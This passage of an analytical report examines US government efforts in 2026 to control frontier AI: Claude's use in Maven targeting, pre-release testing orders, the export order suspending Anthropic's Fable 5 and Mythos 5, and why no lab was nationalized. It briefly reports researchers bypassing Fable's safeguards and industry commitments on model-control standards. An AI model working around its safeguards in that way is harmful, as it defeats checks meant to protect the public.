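The Washington Post reported in March that Maven, with Claude built in, had suggested hundreds of targets, supplied their coordinates and ranked them by importance. Newsweek's *How Trump's Iran War Was Betrayed by AI* (November 2026) says the system helped the military strike more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours, an average of one every 86 seconds. That rate shows why critics doubt the targets were checked carefully, but it doesn't prove carelessness on its own, because many people can check targets at the same time.

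One strike killed about 120 children at a school in Minab. According to press reports citing American officials, the causes were old intelligence, ignored warnings and too much reliance on AI. Palantir says there is no evidence that its software was at fault. The Pentagon had not published its findings by late November, and it is not known whether Claude had any part in selecting the school as a target.

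Amodei said in June that a human makes the final decision on each strike and that he did not know what role, if any, Claude had played in this one, according to The Next Web. It is plausible that he did not know, because Anthropic cannot see the military's questions to Claude. For the same reason, Anthropic could not check whether the Pentagon was respecting the company's two limits. If a person approved every target and that approval was more than a formality, Maven probably stayed within the ban on autonomous warfare.

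Officials also accused Anthropic of questioning an earlier operation. Michael cited a remark by an unnamed Anthropic executive to a military software vendor. Press reports identified the vendor as Palantir and the operation as the January raid that captured Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro. According to the D.C. Circuit, a dispute over whether the contract barred the use of Claude in an overseas operation left the Pentagon unsure that it could rely on the model. Lin noted that nobody had recorded what the executive's concern was, and that Amodei had told the department before the ban that he had no objection to Claude's use in the operation.

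Michael said in September that Maven had stopped using Claude months earlier, and that its users preferred newer versions of ChatGPT and found xAI's Grok much faster. *Palantir affirme que le Pentagone n'utilise plus les modèles d'Anthropic* (Belfiore, 2026) reports that Palantir's technology chief, Shyam Sankar, said the change had not hampered operations. Both men had an interest in making these claims. If they are right, Claude was replaceable within months, and the Pentagon never needed to compel Anthropic to supply it.

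### How close the Pentagon came to controlling Anthropic

Secretary Hegseth's boycott came much closer to nuclear-style control than the designation did. Amazon and Google, which supply Anthropic with computing power, both have military contracts. If they had obeyed his post literally, Anthropic could not have trained new models or served most of its customers. Hegseth could have closed a leading laboratory this way without owning any of it or asking Congress.

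Even without that, the damage could have been serious. More than 100 business customers contacted Anthropic with worries about the designation. The company told Lin that the full set of measures would cost it at least half of its revenue from defence contractors and related clients, and reduce its 2026 revenue by several billion dollars, many times the value of the Pentagon contract. The government's power over Anthropic came mainly from its influence over other companies rather than from its own purchases.

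The threat to use the Defense Production Act was also unusually strong. An order to supply a product without the maker's restrictions would have gone further than anything the Army did to du Pont, which agreed to run Hanford. Lin thought the threat was inconsistent with the designation, because it implied that Anthropic was essential while the designation treated the company as a danger. A government can need a product and still distrust its maker, but that is hard to reconcile with Michael's continued efforts to sign a contract. Hegseth never invoked the act, and it is disputed whether it would have let him remove a company's terms of use.

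What happened next looks much less like atomic control. Anthropic kept its weights, its staff and nearly all its customers, whereas Du Pont could refuse to keep running Hanford but couldn't take the reactors with it or sell plutonium to other customers. Government lawyers pointed out that Anthropic's valuation had risen, although Lin attributed this to her injunction. In April, while the Pentagon was removing Claude, White House officials were discussing Anthropic's new Mythos model with Amodei. The National Security Agency, which is part of the Pentagon, had reportedly begun to use the model. In September, Klare found that many federal agencies still used Claude.

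Under the 1946 Act, the state limited private use of nuclear technology. The 2026 dispute reversed those roles, because Anthropic tried to limit how the state used its AI and officials punished the company for it. They did not try to stop Anthropic from building more powerful models or selling them to the public. Their response fits a government that believes it is in a race and wants the best tools without conditions.

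The agreements and the designation both fail the six tests. The Pentagon was one customer among many, and any supplier of classified work needs the same kind of Top Secret clearance. The designation fails for the same reason, because both laws apply to information technology suppliers in general. The Computer & Communications Industry Association complains of this breadth in *D.C. Circuit's Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026), and 17 former officials told the appeals court that its ruling would "threaten all defense contractors", according to Vincent's *Former U.S. officials urge D.C. Circuit to reconsider* (2026). The boycott might have partly passed the test of permission to release, since it could have stopped Anthropic from serving its models, but Lin suspended it after 27 days and later found it unlawful.

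Anthropic's freedom to refuse depended on that court order and on its many other customers. Refusing would have been much harder for xAI, which in 2025 could have earned almost half as much from the Pentagon as from all its other customers.

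## Government testing of AI models before release

While the Pentagon was fighting Anthropic over the military use of Claude, other officials were working on pre-release review, in which the government tests an AI model before the developer releases it. Under Biden, companies agreed to the tests voluntarily. By autumn 2026 critics on the left and the right were calling the arrangement a licence, although no federal law required companies to take part.

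### The reporting duty of 2023

In July 2023 seven companies, including OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, made a non-binding promise to the White House to test their models for security risks before release, partly with outside experts. Eight more companies made the same promise in September.

Biden added a legal duty to report in Executive Order 14110, signed on 30 October 2023. Any company that trained a model with more than 10²⁶ operations, or planned to, had to tell the government about the training, who held the weights, how it protected them, and how the model had done in safety tests. For models trained mainly on biological sequences such as DNA, the threshold was a thousand times lower, because officials feared someone could use them to design pathogens. Owners of computing clusters capable of 10²⁰ operations a second, or about 100,000 H100s, had to report those too.

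Probably no model on sale at the time exceeded the main threshold, which the Diffusion Rule later reused for model weights. Reaching that threshold in a 90-day training run would have taken about 32,000 H100s.

Biden based the reporting duty on a part of the Defense Production Act that lets the government demand information from industry. This part is milder than the one Hegseth later threatened to use against Anthropic. Anyone who wilfully refused to comply risked a $10,000 fine or a year in prison. The Commerce Department made its first demands by early 2024 and proposed a permanent rule requiring quarterly reports that September, but never finalized the rule.

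After sending in its report, a company could release the model the same day, whatever the tests had found. Even so, Trump campaigned against the order, saying it hindered innovation, and revoked it on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office. The federal government had partly passed the test of permission to release for about a year, because the law required notice, but it failed the test after the revocation. In September 2025, California's legislature revived the 10²⁶ threshold in SB 53, which requires developers to publish safety information when they release a new frontier model.

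### A testing institute with three names

Company reports are of limited use to a government that can't test a model itself. In November 2023 the Commerce Department announced the US AI Safety Institute, part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology, which develops technical standards for industry. In August 2024 OpenAI and Anthropic each agreed to give the institute access to major new models before and after release. The institute and its British counterpart tested an upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1, and published the results that November and December. They measured how well the models could help with biological research, hacking and software development, but had no power to delay a release.

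Trump kept the AI Safety Institute, but on 3 June 2025 Commerce Secretary Lutnick renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation and complained that officials had used national security as a pretext for censorship and regulation. The center remained the companies' contact for voluntary tests. In May 2026 the Commerce Department announced new testing agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026) describes this as a sharp change from the White House's earlier approach.

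By November 2026 the centre had a third name, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. Trump had told agencies to use "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence", according to The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026). PBS News' *AP sources* (2026) describes recent requests for the centre's staff to report informally to a White House office, which raised concerns about their independence. The Atomic Energy Commission had more protection from the president, because its members needed the Senate's consent and it had to keep a joint committee of Congress fully informed.

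### The order Trump postponed and the one he signed

In early May 2026 the White House was considering a formal federal role in vetting every new model, according to Axios' *New frontier of AI forces Trump's heavy hand* (2026), which cites The New York Times. Some officials wanted the government to see each model before release but not to block it. The discussion was prompted by Anthropic's Mythos, a model unusually good at finding flaws in software. Kevin Hassett, the director of the National Economic Council, then compared the planned reviews to those of the Food and Drug Administration, which must approve a new drug before anyone can sell it. Other officials had to walk back the comparison, according to Axios' *AI executive action stalled by infighting* (2026).

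Trump was due to sign an order on 21 May but put it off, saying he did not like "certain aspects" of it. He reportedly changed his mind after calls from David Sacks, his former AI adviser, and other technology leaders (Mitchell, *Trump Signs Scaled-Back Executive Order on Preventing AI Cyber Threats*, 2026). The review period fell from 90 days to 30 between the two versions (Semafor, *Trump signs AI order after delay*, 2026), which is the clearest clue to what they disliked. The best downloadable models were only three to six months behind, so a 90-day wait could have erased an American company's whole lead over them by the time of release. A 30-day wait would erase at most a third of that lead, so a government that feared losing a race would prefer it.

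Trump signed the new version, Executive Order 14409, on 2 June. Section 3 of the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* sets out this process:

1. Security agencies develop a classified benchmark of AI models' cyber capabilities and decide how capable a model must be to count as a "covered frontier model".
2. A developer can ask whether a model it is working on meets that definition. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides, after consulting other officials.
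3. If it does, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to "other trusted partners".
4. The developer and the government choose those partners together. The partners get early access so that they can strengthen the defences of critical infrastructure, such as power grids and banks.

The benchmark covers only cyber capability. A model that could help someone make a biological weapon would not qualify on that ground, although Biden's 2024 memorandum also asked for tests of biological, chemical and nuclear risks. Trump put the Treasury, the NSA and the civilian cybersecurity agency in charge of the process. They must consult the Commerce Department, which houses the testing centre.

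The 30 days end when the developer gives the model to trusted partners, not when it puts the model on general sale. Trump set no limit on how long partners may have the model to themselves, so a company that follows every step could wait much longer than a month before selling the model to the public.

In section 3(c) of the June order, Trump wrote that nothing in the section authorizes a mandatory "licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models. This stops officials from citing section 3 as their authority for licensing, but it does not ban licensing, and section 5 preserves all the powers agencies have under other laws. Ten days later the Commerce Department used one of those powers, export control, to make Anthropic withdraw two models. In the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, Adam Conner calls the administration's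 actions a "stark contradiction" of the order. They contradicted the policy most readers would have inferred from section 3(c), though not its wording.

*Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight*, from the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, argues that section 3(c) ruled out an "FDA for AI" while the rest of the section supplied a government benchmark for dangerous capabilities, which such a regulator would need. Biden's order had relied on the amount of computation used in training, which is easy to measure but only a rough guide to what a model can do.

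### Thirteen days for GPT-5.6

OpenAI planned to release GPT-5.6 to everyone on 26 June 2026. At the government's request, it instead gave the model to a small group of partners whose names it had shared with officials. Sam Altman publicly called this "bad news", according to the Center for American Progress. The risk analysis firm Stratfor reports that OpenAI also said such a process should not become the "long-term default". On 8 July the press reported that the administration had approved a broad launch, and OpenAI released the model the next day.

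OpenAI's delay was short, but it came before the agencies had finished designing the voluntary framework that Trump had ordered.

*The White House is now deciding who gets access* (Constantin, 2026) describes a CNBC report of 17 July that the administration was dictating which organisations could use new models from Anthropic and OpenAI. Anthropic had previously chosen who could use Mythos through its Project Glasswing, and OpenAI had run a similar programme called Daybreak. According to CNBC, both partner lists now needed government approval under a programme called Gold Eagle, although Trump's June order had described a joint choice. The White House replied that participation was voluntary. CNBC relied on two anonymous sources, so its claim needs some caution, but OpenAI's own statement about sharing its partners' names is consistent with it.

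Google also let the government see its 3.5 Flash Cyber model early, according to *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (Forlini, 2026).

### A framework the public cannot read

The framework was due on 1 August. On 3 August a White House official confirmed that it was final but gave no details, according to CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*. The next day officials went through it with staff from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Nvidia and some smaller companies. Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026) reported that only participating companies would see the details, so other developers and allied governments had to guess how the process worked.

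People briefed at the meetings described some of the framework's contents to reporters. According to Axios' *Scoop* (2026), it covers closed models with "state-of-the-art" capabilities and national security risks, but defines neither term clearly. During the 30-day review, the models would stay in high-security environments, with limits on which employees could open them and detailed logs of who did. Several offices would share the review. Officials encouraged companies to submit models as close as possible to the versions they would release.

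Late submission makes the tests more realistic because developers keep changing a model until shortly before release, but it also gives the government no say during development. By contrast, the Atomic Energy Commission examined a reactor's design before construction began.

The exemption for open models is harder to defend on safety grounds, because a company that discovers a danger can withdraw a closed model but not an open one. Officials seem to have seen this problem. Mitchell (2026), in *SCOOP*, reports that they told the companies on 4 August that they were considering whether to include open models. Nvidia's staff took part in the meetings, and Jensen Huang, who favours open models, had met Trump and Lutnick the week before. Those contacts may help to explain the exemption, but their timing alone doesn't establish that.

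The benchmarks and thresholds are classified, and the framework is unclassified but unpublished, according to The Next Web. There is a reasonable case for keeping the thresholds secret, because an AI developer could adjust a model to score just under a published cyber limit, much as Nvidia designed the H20 around the chip limits. But a company would gain no such advantage from learning who decides, how long the decision takes or how to contest it. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations, whom Forlini quotes, objected to "secret, voluntary rules" for such an important technology.

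The White House had still not released the framework on 10 September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. It remained unpublished on 13 October, when *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) listed what outsiders did not know, including which models the framework covered, who could read it, and whether companies could share a model with foreign governments during its review.

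### The September accord and the position in December

On 29 September Trump and six companies (SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic) signed a broader safety accord. The Straits Times reported that the companies accepted independent audits and safeguards against AI systems accessing computers without permission, and that Trump planned a ten-member oversight board. Basu (2026) sums up the president's terms as press ahead, project optimism and "police yourselves" in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*.

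On 3 December, the companies and the administration's AI task force agreed on the accord's first deadlines. By 31 December, each company is to set up an internal team to monitor the safety of its models and hire an outside auditor to do the same (Faisal, 2026, *Trump's AI Task Force Gives Six Tech Giants Until Dec 31*). Reviews by company boards and standards for controlling models are due in January (Stan, 2026, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*). The accord remains nonbinding (Political Wire, 2026, *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines*), and a company that misses a deadline faces no penalty. Each company also hires its own auditor, whereas a reactor owner cannot choose the government's inspectors.

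In early December 2026, pre-release review still had no basis in statute. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) describes three proposals that would provide one. Each would set up a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before any advanced model's release. The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, would put government testers inside the companies, but most of its provisions would take effect only after 18 months.

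### Comparison with a reactor licence

Neither Biden's reporting duty nor Trump's review has all the parts of the reactor licence that Congress introduced in 1954.

| | Reactor licence, from 1954 | Biden's reporting duty, 2023 to 2025 | Trump's review, from June 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legal duty | Get a permit to build and a licence to operate | Report on models above 10²⁶ operations | None |
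| Published standard | Safety regulations | A computation threshold, but no required level of safety | None; the cyber threshold is classified |
| Hearing | Available to anyone whose interests the licence affects | None | None in the order |
| Inspection | Government inspectors visit during construction and operation | Companies send in their own test results | The government tests models that companies submit |
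| Penalty | Prison for operating without a licence | Up to a year in prison for refusing to report | None in the order |

A dispute over a reactor near Detroit shows how much the right to a hearing mattered. In 1956 the Atomic Energy Commission gave a group of power companies a permit to build an experimental reactor there, despite its own safety advisers' doubts. Trade unions, including the car workers' union, demanded a hearing and then sued. They won in the appeals court in 1960 but lost in the Supreme Court in 1961. The reactor went ahead, but the commission had to defend its decision in public for almost five years.

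Under the June order, nobody outside the government and the company could bring such a challenge over an AI model. A hospital that feared cyberattacks could not object to a release, and a company left off the list of trusted partners would not know what standard it had failed to meet. Trump stated in section 5 that the order gives nobody a right to sue the government, but a company could still sue under the Constitution or another law, as Anthropic did over the Pentagon's measures.

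### Could a company refuse?

The administration can point out that the order contains no penalty and that companies agreed to testing long before anyone threatened them. OpenAI and Anthropic signed their first agreements in 2024, when the government had no system for holding back models. Just Security notes that industries often accept voluntary rules out of self-interest, and argues that the June order strengthens both the White House and the AI industry. A developer might well want the NSA to find a dangerous capability before criminals do, for example.

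Critics answer that a company cannot safely refuse. By 26 June, the government had forced Anthropic's Fable model off the market and OpenAI had limited GPT-5.6. *What Should Be Done* (2026), published by the right-leaning Foundation for American Innovation, treats these events as confirming its author's view, first argued when Trump signed the order, that the order created an involuntary approval system in practice. Conner, writing for a liberal think tank, agrees. He thinks OpenAI had learned from seeing the government punish Anthropic twice, first over the Pentagon contract and then through export controls.

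Both sides have good evidence, because companies were willing to let the government test their models, but OpenAI was reluctant to delay a release. It had planned a full launch, accepted the delay two weeks after the export order, and complained about it in public. A court might have protected OpenAI if it had refused, but a ruling could have taken longer than the delay itself. Judge Lin took 27 days to suspend Hegseth's boycott of Anthropic, about twice as long as OpenAI had to wait.

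A licence would apply to every model of a given kind, so one postponed launch does not make a licensing system. Axios' *AI+ Government* calls the administration's habit of intervening case by case without clear rules "shadow AI policy". That term describes the summer of 2026 better. This approach may also be worse for companies than licensing. A reactor company could read the safety rules and appeal if the commission refused its application, but an AI company has neither protection if officials ask it to wait.

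Conner worries that officials could abuse this discretion, for example by giving one political party early access to a model and denying it to the other, but he offers no evidence that they have. He also accepts that a president may need to restrict a dangerous model temporarily. He wants Congress to grant that power with mandatory disclosure, court review and perhaps a way for Congress to overrule the decision. A formal licensing system would probably need Congress's approval anyway, because the Supreme Court ruled in 2022 that agencies need clear authority from Congress to make decisions of vast economic importance.

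On paper, Trump's framework does not require companies to get government permission before releasing a model, and those that volunteer for review can still release their models when they choose. GPT-5.6 is a borderline case, because officials asked OpenAI to wait but did not order it to. The federal government did partly impose a permission requirement in June 2026 through the export order on Anthropic's models, which the company could not decline.

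## The June 2026 export order on two Anthropic models

On Tuesday 9 June 2026, Anthropic released two versions of one AI model. Claude Fable 5 was for general use and had heavy safeguards. Claude Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to Project Glasswing partners, for defending computer systems. Both versions were unavailable to all customers by the night of Friday 12 June.

### From release to recall

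According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), American and British government testers helped to attack Fable's safeguards in the weeks before the launch. No law required Anthropic to get US government approval for the release, but the Miami Herald's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026) reports that a person close to the company told Reuters the government had approved it.

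Amazon researchers triggered the order by reporting that they had bypassed some of Fable's safeguards, according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). Anthropic considered the bypass minor because weaker models, one of them Chinese, could produce the same results. An official said the administration had first asked Anthropic to pause the release, without success, according to Axios' *Trump admin blocks foreign access to Anthropic's most powerful AI* (2026). Emil Michael of the Pentagon later said the company was under export controls within two hours of refusing, as Stan (2026) reports in *Emil Michael says export controls can keep AI labs in line*.

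The letter, signed by Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick, reached Anthropic at 5:21 p.m. on 12 June. It required a licence before any foreign national, inside or outside the United States, could use either model. This included Anthropic's own foreign employees, and Lutnick threatened "prompt criminal and civil penalties" for violations. The order did not forbid Americans to use the models, but Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone. Its older models stayed available. Spencer Fane's *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026), a law firm's note, reports that the company had roughly 90 minutes to comply.

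Anthropic's technical staff then met officials almost every day. On 14 June a senior official blamed the order on the company's "recklessness", according to Lawrence's *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models* (2026). The same day, more than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts asked Lutnick to lift the restrictions. On 18 June two Democrats and two Republicans in the House sent him twelve questions, including whether other companies' models had the same capability and what Anthropic would have to do to get the order lifted (Office of Rep. Liccardo, *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations*, 2026).

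On 26 June, Lutnick dropped the licence requirement for Mythos for a list of organisations, according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). The exemption also covered the organisations' foreign staff and Anthropic's own. He kept the requirement for Fable until 30 June, when he withdrew all the controls, and Fable returned the next day. Customers had been able to use Fable for three days before the order, then had no access for more than two weeks.

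In return, Anthropic agreed to look for security risks in the two models and fix them, to tell the government about malicious activity, and to work with officials on protocols for these and future models, according to Thomas, Freifeld and Seetharaman (2026), in *US lifts curbs on Anthropic's Fable, Mythos AI models*. The company had also trained a new filter that, by its own figures, blocks the reported bypass in over 99% of cases, at the price of refusing more harmless requests. Anthropic published its own, longer list of commitments:

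- Government testers get earlier access to models that advance the frontier in areas relevant to national security, and to their safeguards.
- The company reports serious bypasses and misuse quickly, and shares its threat reports before it publishes them.
- It assigns staff and "a significant compute allocation" to joint research and government testing.
- It works towards a voluntary security standard for the whole industry.

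Some of this continued work Anthropic had done with the government for nearly two years, but the penalty changed because Lutnick reserved the right to reimpose the licence requirement if the company broke its commitments. President Trump had described the testing as voluntary on 2 June, and other developers could in principle decline it, but Anthropic now risked losing its foreign customers if it refused.

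### Individual notice and deemed exports

The Export Administration Regulations cover civilian goods, software and technology that also have military uses. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) usually controls an item by publishing a rule that applies to every seller. It can also write privately to one company to say that certain exports now need a licence. The requirement in this "is informed" letter applies as soon as the company receives it. Nvidia got such letters about its chips in 2022 and 2025.

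Lutnick cited two powers, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). One is a regulation that lets BIS send these letters when goods might reach military intelligence services in certain countries, including China and Russia. The other is a clause in the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 that allows "interim controls" on emerging technology essential to national security. An export control expert told Reuters that the department had never used the second power.

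Lutnick applied the order to foreign nationals inside the United States through the rule on deemed exports, which does not count permanent residents as foreign. BIS had exempted deemed exports from its 2022 chip licence requirement, but Lutnick's June letter did not exempt them, so foreign researchers at Anthropic could not lawfully work with their employer's newest models. The law professor Alan Rozenshtein points out in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (2026) that such a ban could shut out some of the people needed to fix the problem.

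It is doubtful that using a model counts as exporting it. Rozenshtein distinguishes three things the government might be controlling:

- **The weights.** They fit the law best, because they are the technology itself, but they never leave Anthropic's servers. A control on weights would therefore bind foreign employees and leave ordinary users alone.
- **The answers.** The regulations define technology as information needed to develop or use a controlled item, such as software for cyberattacks. Some answers might qualify, but most have nothing to do with hacking.
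- **Access to the running model.** This is what the order covered, and it has the weakest support in earlier practice.

BIS had advised companies in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that letting customers use software over the internet is not an export. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* adds a comparison with ordinary programs. Programmers write source code, which people can read, and a computer turns it into object code, which people mostly can't. Showing source code to a foreigner in the United States is a deemed export, but sharing object code isn't, even though a skilled engineer can sometimes reconstruct the source code from it. The government's best answer is that a rival can use distillation to acquire some of a model's technology from its replies, without seeing its weights. But if the possibility of laborious reconstruction doesn't make sharing object code a deemed export,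 it is hard to see why it should make sharing a chatbot's replies one. The House apparently thought BIS needed more authority over remote access, since it had passed the Remote Access Security Act in January.

The order was also much broader than the regulation behind it. Lutnick's order covered Canadians and Britons, although a worry about Chinese and Russian intelligence services would normally lead to a ban only on sales to those services or countries. He may have chosen a worldwide ban because spies can open accounts anywhere, but he did not explain the choice.

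### Reasons and judicial review

The government published neither the order nor its evidence, but journalists obtained copies of the letter within days. Reuters reported that the letter raised the fear that foreign military intelligence might use the models. *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026), a Bloomberg report carried by News Times, says that Lutnick gave no basis for the restrictions. Both descriptions are fair, because he named the risk that the regulation requires but gave no facts to show it existed. Anthropic said on 12 June that it had received only verbal evidence of a bypass.

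Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, defended the decision before a House committee in July. He said it rested on an evaluation of the risks and not on a phone call, according to S&P Global (2026). When members asked whether his bureau had done its own analysis, he pointed to the Commerce Department's AI testing centre. Anthropic says the centre's researchers had tested both the old and new safeguards and considered them "extraordinarily strong". Strong safeguards can still have a gap, but without a published assessment, outsiders could not tell how serious this one was. Kessler also confirmed that the State, Defense and Energy departments, which help decide on licence applications, had not formally reviewed the letter.

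A court could have reviewed the order only on narrow grounds. The 2018 Act exempts export controls from most of the Administrative Procedure Act (50 U.S.C. § 4821), which requires agencies to consult the public on new rules and lets judges strike down arbitrary decisions. The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, held in *State of Washington v. U.S. Dept. of State* (2021) that this exemption made the Commerce Department's export decisions effectively unreviewable. That case concerned published rules on computer files for printing guns, and the ruling does not bind judges in Washington, D.C.

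People can still argue in court that an official violated the Constitution or exceeded the powers in the statute, though the second argument rarely succeeds. Legion LegalTech, an Anthropic customer with staff in Canada, made the second argument in a lawsuit filed on 23 June, so the dispute over whether access is an export would have been central to the case. Lutnick withdrew the order a week later, which left nothing for an injunction to stop. Anthropic had sued over the Pentagon's measures in March, but this time it complied and negotiated. It was preparing to sell shares to the public, and suing would have worked better than negotiating only if a court had ruled within days.

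### Compared with the law of 1946

| | Atomic Energy Act of 1946 | Order of 12 June 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Speed | Ten months from Truman's request to enactment | Hours from the company's refusal to the letter |
| Legal basis | A statute written for atomic energy | A general export law of 2018 |
| People covered | Everyone in the country | Foreign nationals in law, all users in practice |
| Activities covered | Production, ownership, research data, patents and exports | Access to two models from one company |
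| First relaxation | After five years | After 14 days, with full withdrawal after 18 |

Export control law and early nuclear law are more alike in their penalties than in other respects. A wilful violation of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 can bring 20 years in prison, twice the maximum under the Atomic Energy Act of 1946 for disclosing restricted data without intent to injure the United States.

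While it lasted, the order partly passed three of the six tests. On permission, officials blocked an individual release. On staff clearance, they restricted some people who do commercial frontier work, but by nationality and without investigating anyone. On supply abroad, they extended controls from chips to models, which the Diffusion Rule's clause on weights had done only on paper. Anthropic still owned the models, could publish its research and could train a successor. An AI version of the 1946 Act would have barred a private company from all three.

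### A precedent, or a limit on control

The order was arguably the closest the US government came to nuclear-style control of AI. Officials took a finished product, which Anthropic says it had deployed to hundreds of millions of people, off the world market in one evening without a hearing or a vote. Defense Secretary Hegseth's boycott could have harmed the company more, but a judge suspended it, while the export order took full effect. When Lutnick lifted the export order, he wrote that his department had worked with Anthropic "to analyze and approve Fable 5", according to Enterprise AI World's *Anthropic Enables the Redeployment of Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026). Approving products is a licensing authority's job, but Trump had disclaimed any licensing requirement only four weeks earlier.

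Loveless (2026), in *Two Export-Control Readings of the Fable 5 Suspension*, gives an export lawyer's case for stopping the possible export first and settling the technical argument afterwards. This makes sense if waiting could allow permanent harm, since a company can switch a model back on but nobody can undo a cyberattack. But every developer's safeguards have gaps. Anthropic argued that applying the same standard to everyone would stop all new releases, and Rozenshtein noted reports that officials had no plans to apply it to comparable models. That makes the order look more like an emergency measure against one company, or a punishment, than a policy on dangerous AI.

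Critics also doubt that export controls can work on software. R Street Institute's *The Fable Fiasco* argues that such controls need physical chokepoints, where inspectors can count items by serial number. But on 12 June Anthropic was able to cut off every user at once, which suggests that controls can work on models that run only on their developer's machines. The objection is much stronger for models that anyone can download. If a downloadable Chinese model could already produce the results in the Amazon report, as Anthropic found, the order kept little from a foreign intelligence service.

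The order's short life is the main evidence that economic use limits such control. In 1946 no business sold plutonium, so a state monopoly took no customers from anyone. Fable had paying users from its first day, and Rozenshtein thought a long ban could shake confidence in the whole American AI industry. On the day of the order, an official told Axios that Trump "does not want to hurt the industry". The same official also said the models might need to stay locked down for only a few weeks, until the government had strengthened its own defences. Commercial pressure did not prevent the order, though it probably shortened it. The withdrawal wasn't simply a retreat, because the order lasted about as long as the official had suggested and ended with promises that officials wanted.

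Officials have since threatened to use the power again. Kessler told the House committee that companies now knew BIS had "tools at our disposal" if they did not follow the process in Trump's June order. In October Michael, by then a vice chair of the White House's AI task force, agreed that export controls were an appropriate way to make uncooperative companies comply. No second order against an AI model had become known by early December 2026, but such letters are private, and the first became public because Anthropic announced it.

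Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026) points out that private letters are often a first step towards public restrictions. In 2022 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) issued a general rule about six weeks after its letters to Nvidia and AMD. Nearly six months after its letter to Anthropic, BIS had issued no comparable rule for models. It issued a rule on remote access in November, but announced it as a rule on chips and servers. It had still not published a standard for what would lead it to send developers another letter.

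## Why no government took over an AI company

No state took ownership of a frontier AI developer or its key assets between 2020 and December 2026. American officials blocked Anthropic's products and tried to cut off its customers, but did not take its shares or model weights. China did not nationalize a leading laboratory either, although *AI 2027* had forecast that takeovers would begin there by mid-2026. The Cairo Review's *Will Washington and Beijing Nationalize AI Labs?* judges that the United States is "not close to formal nationalization".

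The possible reasons include law, money, scarce staff, politics, and the fact that officials could easily use AI without owning it. Some of these obstacles also existed in 1942, but the US government took control of atomic energy anyway, so those obstacles alone can't explain why governments treated AI differently.

### What the law allows

Defense Secretary Hegseth mentioned the Defense Production Act of 1950 when he threatened Anthropic. Title I of the act lets the president put government orders first and allocate materials, services and facilities for national defence. A president might use it to claim computing time in a private data centre, but not to take the data centre itself. The original act included a power to requisition property, but Congress let that power expire in 1953.

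A military draft law of 1948 goes further by letting the president take possession of a company's plant, for fair compensation, if the company refuses to fill certain orders for the armed forces. But the law covers goods that Congress has authorized exclusively for military use, so a model that millions of civilians also use would probably not qualify.

A president who seized an AI company without a statute would face the precedent of the steel seizure case, *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v. Sawyer*. On 8 April 1952 Harry Truman ordered his commerce secretary to take over most of the country's steel mills, because a strike threatened the supply of weapons for the Korean War. The Supreme Court ruled against him six to three on 2 June. Justice Hugo Black wrote that a president needs authority from Congress or the Constitution for such an order, and that Truman had it from neither. Justice Robert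 Jackson added that a president's power is weakest when he acts against the will of Congress, which in 1947 had rejected a proposal to allow such seizures. An AI company's lawyers could similarly argue that Congress showed its will when it let the requisition power expire in 1953.

The steel companies got their mills back after 55 days. A seizure of model weights would be much harder to reverse, because officials could copy the files on the first day. A court could later order them to delete the copies, but would struggle to check that they had.

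The law therefore made a takeover risky for a president acting alone, but that does not explain why neither Biden nor Trump asked Congress for the power, as Truman did for atomic energy. At least one senator, Marsha Blackburn, had considered the idea. The Cairo Review cites her draft bill, which mentions "potential nationalization or other strategic measures" for artificial superintelligence, and interprets this as early contingency planning.

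### What compensation would have cost

Under the Fifth Amendment, the US government must pay "just compensation" when it takes private property for public use, and courts usually set this at fair market value. An AI company's owners could probably claim for much more than buildings and computers. In 1949 the Supreme Court held that the Army owed the owner of an Omaha laundry it had taken over during the Second World War for the value of the laundry's customer routes as well as its plant. In 1984 the court held that trade secrets can be property under the Fifth Amendment, and that ruling would probably cover model weights and training methods.

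OpenAI's investors valued the company at $852 billion in March 2026, and Anthropic's valuation had reached $900 billion by June (NOTUS, *Trump's Plan to Meet With AI Companies Was News to AI Companies*). The largest single claim in a takeover might have come from Microsoft, which owned 27% of OpenAI in October 2025 (Nolan, 2025, *OpenAI completes for-profit restructuring and grants Microsoft a 27% stake*). The next table compares these values with American defence spending of about $1 trillion a year.

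| Shares | Value | Share of a year's defence spending |
|---|---|---|
| 5% of OpenAI | $42.6 billion | 4% |
| Microsoft's 27% of OpenAI | About $230 billion | 23% |
| All of OpenAI | $852 billion | 85% |
| All of Anthropic | $900 billion | 90% |
| Both companies | $1.75 trillion | 175% |

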